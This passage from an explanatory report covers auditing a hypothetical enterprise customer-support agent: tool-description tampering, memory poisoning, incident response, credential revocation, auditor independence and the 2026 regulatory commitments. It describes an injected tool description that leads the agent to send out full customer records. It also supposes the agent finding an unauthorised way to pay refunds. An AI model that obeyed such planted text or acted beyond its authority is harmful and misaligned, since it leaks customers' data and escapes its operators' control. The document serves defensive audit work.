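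An altered tool description is easy to overlook because none of the company's own code changes. Suppose the company adds a delivery-tracking tool from an outside supplier. If the supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's system, adds "include the customer's full record with each request" to the tool's description, the agent may start including it. The runtime auditor must then find out which runs used the new description.

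The harness can guard against this by storing a hash of the approved description and refusing to load the tool if the hash no longer matches. The hash stays the same if only the program behind the description changes, so the company should also limit what it sends to the tool, for example to an order number.

Not every small change needs a full audit. After correcting a spelling mistake in the standing instructions, engineers can run only the regression tests. A new model needs a fresh search for attacks, because the regression tests contain only attacks that worked on earlier versions.

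The support agent's memory changes even when no new version is released, so someone should read its saved notes on a schedule and check where each one came from.

### After an incident

Suppose a customer reports receiving an email with another person's payment history. The company first blocks the agent's credentials to stop the leak. An investigator then copies the agent's trace, memory and configuration before anyone restarts it or cleans its memory. A false note in memory may have caused the leak, and deleting it would destroy the evidence.

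The runtime auditor then reconstructs the run and looks for other runs that went wrong for the same reason. The permissions auditor lists what else the agent could have reached, in case the logs are incomplete. Testers reproduce the fault on an isolated copy and check the repair. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advise companies to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume. They also recommend giving outsiders a way to report problems, which would have mattered here because the customer noticed first.

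Their guide focuses on what they call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's stated or implied limits without instructions from the operator or an attacker. It could be a control incident if the support agent found an unauthorised way to pay a refund while the payment service was down. An email that resulted from a forged note would not be one, because the guide treats prompt injection as an instruction. The company would still have a data breach, so it needs an incident plan that covers both cases. Investigators often can't tell which case they have until they have read the trace.

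### Retiring the agent

Shutting down an agent does not revoke its access. Anyone who found a copy of the support agent's database credential could still access 200,000 records, and nobody would be watching for misuse.

The permissions auditor starts from the inventory and has the company revoke each credential, remove connections to outside tools and cancel scheduled tasks. The auditor then tries each old credential to confirm that it no longer works. Some systems issue temporary tokens that remain valid after the company revokes the main credential, so the auditor should repeat the test after those tokens are due to expire.

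Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that a company can't revoke authority it can't locate, and proposes a named owner for every decision from an agent's registration to its retirement. Shared credentials also make revocation difficult. If the support agent uses the same database account as the billing system, revoking that account's access would stop the billing system too. Giving each agent its own identity at the design stage avoids this.

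The company also has to decide what happens to the agent's memory. If it holds only old notes about customers, deleting it is usually best for privacy. If an investigation is open, the company should keep a sealed copy that no agent can load. If the memory will pass to a new agent, it counts as a new data source, and testers should first check it for planted instructions.

The company should keep the logs after it retires the agent, because complaints can arrive months after the agent's last email. It should also save the final fingerprint of the hash chain and the public key for checking signatures. If the log identifies customers by keyed hashes, the company also needs to keep the secret key, or investigators can't connect a complaint to a run. Deleting that key at the end of the retention period makes the remaining log much harder to link to individuals.

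There is little official guidance on retiring agents. AWS's procedure for access reviews has no step for it. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked the public how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity.

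### Who carries out the audits

The team that built the agent should run the frequent checks, such as automatic scans and regression tests, because it has the code, understands the tools and can fix faults the same day. But it is likely to repeat its own assumptions when it tests. For example, a team that believes the email tool accepts only internal addresses won't spend much time trying outside ones.

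A team can assess its own agent with Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, which has seven questions on matters such as agent-specific credentials, clear records and human control, and suggests remedies. Google presents it as a way to start conversations, not as a replacement for professional advice. One question is whether the team has tested the agent against prompt injection, and a team could truthfully answer yes after trying five old attacks.

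A separate internal team can check such answers, but it needs read access to the database's permission list, the payment service's settings and the original logs, because the builders' summary could leave out anything they overlooked. The team should report to someone other than the manager responsible for launching the agent, and should have the power to delay a release.

Outside auditors have less reason to protect the project, though they may want the company to hire them again. They need the standing instructions, the harness's code, the tool definitions and an isolated copy to attack. Without these, they would spend much of their time working out how the agent is built, and a failure to break it would be weaker evidence that it is secure. For the runtime audit, they can work mostly with logs that have keyed hashes in place of names, and ask for the full text of particular runs.

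Even a willing company can't give auditors access to everything. The company behind the support agent, for example, rents its model, so its auditors can't inspect how the vendor trained it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends fitting security guidance to the layers that each party controls. For an audit, the company would have to rely on the vendor's published tests of the model and examine the harness, tools and credentials itself.

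Government testers can face political pressure, even though they have no commercial interest in the result. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at NIST's AI centre, CAISI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The contract or law that appoints an auditor should therefore specify who chooses the scope, who sees the findings first and whether the auditor may publish them.

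### Duties and commitments in December 2026

The official work that deals most directly with agents is American and voluntary. Besides the guide to incidents, NIST (2026) released a draft on 9 November that classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them, and it is taking comments until 18 December. The draft provides common terms for later standards and practice guides (Hamin, 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's wider AI Agent Standards Initiative prioritises industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. A company can use this material to plan an audit, but it can't yet cite a finished NIST standard that its agent has passed.

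The EU's logging rules are binding law but don't apply yet. In the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the same six-month minimum for providers, who develop the systems.

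These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027, with other high-risk deadlines moving to 2028. The amendment kept the requirement for providers to monitor their systems after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

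Whether the Act's logging rules apply depends on what a system is used for, not on whether it is an agent. The support agent probably falls outside them, because answering complaints about orders isn't a high-risk use. If the company later had the agent decide who gets credit, the rules could apply, and a plan to delete email text after 90 days might conflict with the six-month minimum.

The White House deadlines apply to companies as a whole. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the voluntary agreement of September 2026 behind them, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards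 for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

Some of these controls are relevant to agents. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the aim of ensuring that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But the pledges set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also do not bind companies that build agents on these developers' models, so the support agent's owner will have to commission any outside audit of the agent's database credential and email tool.
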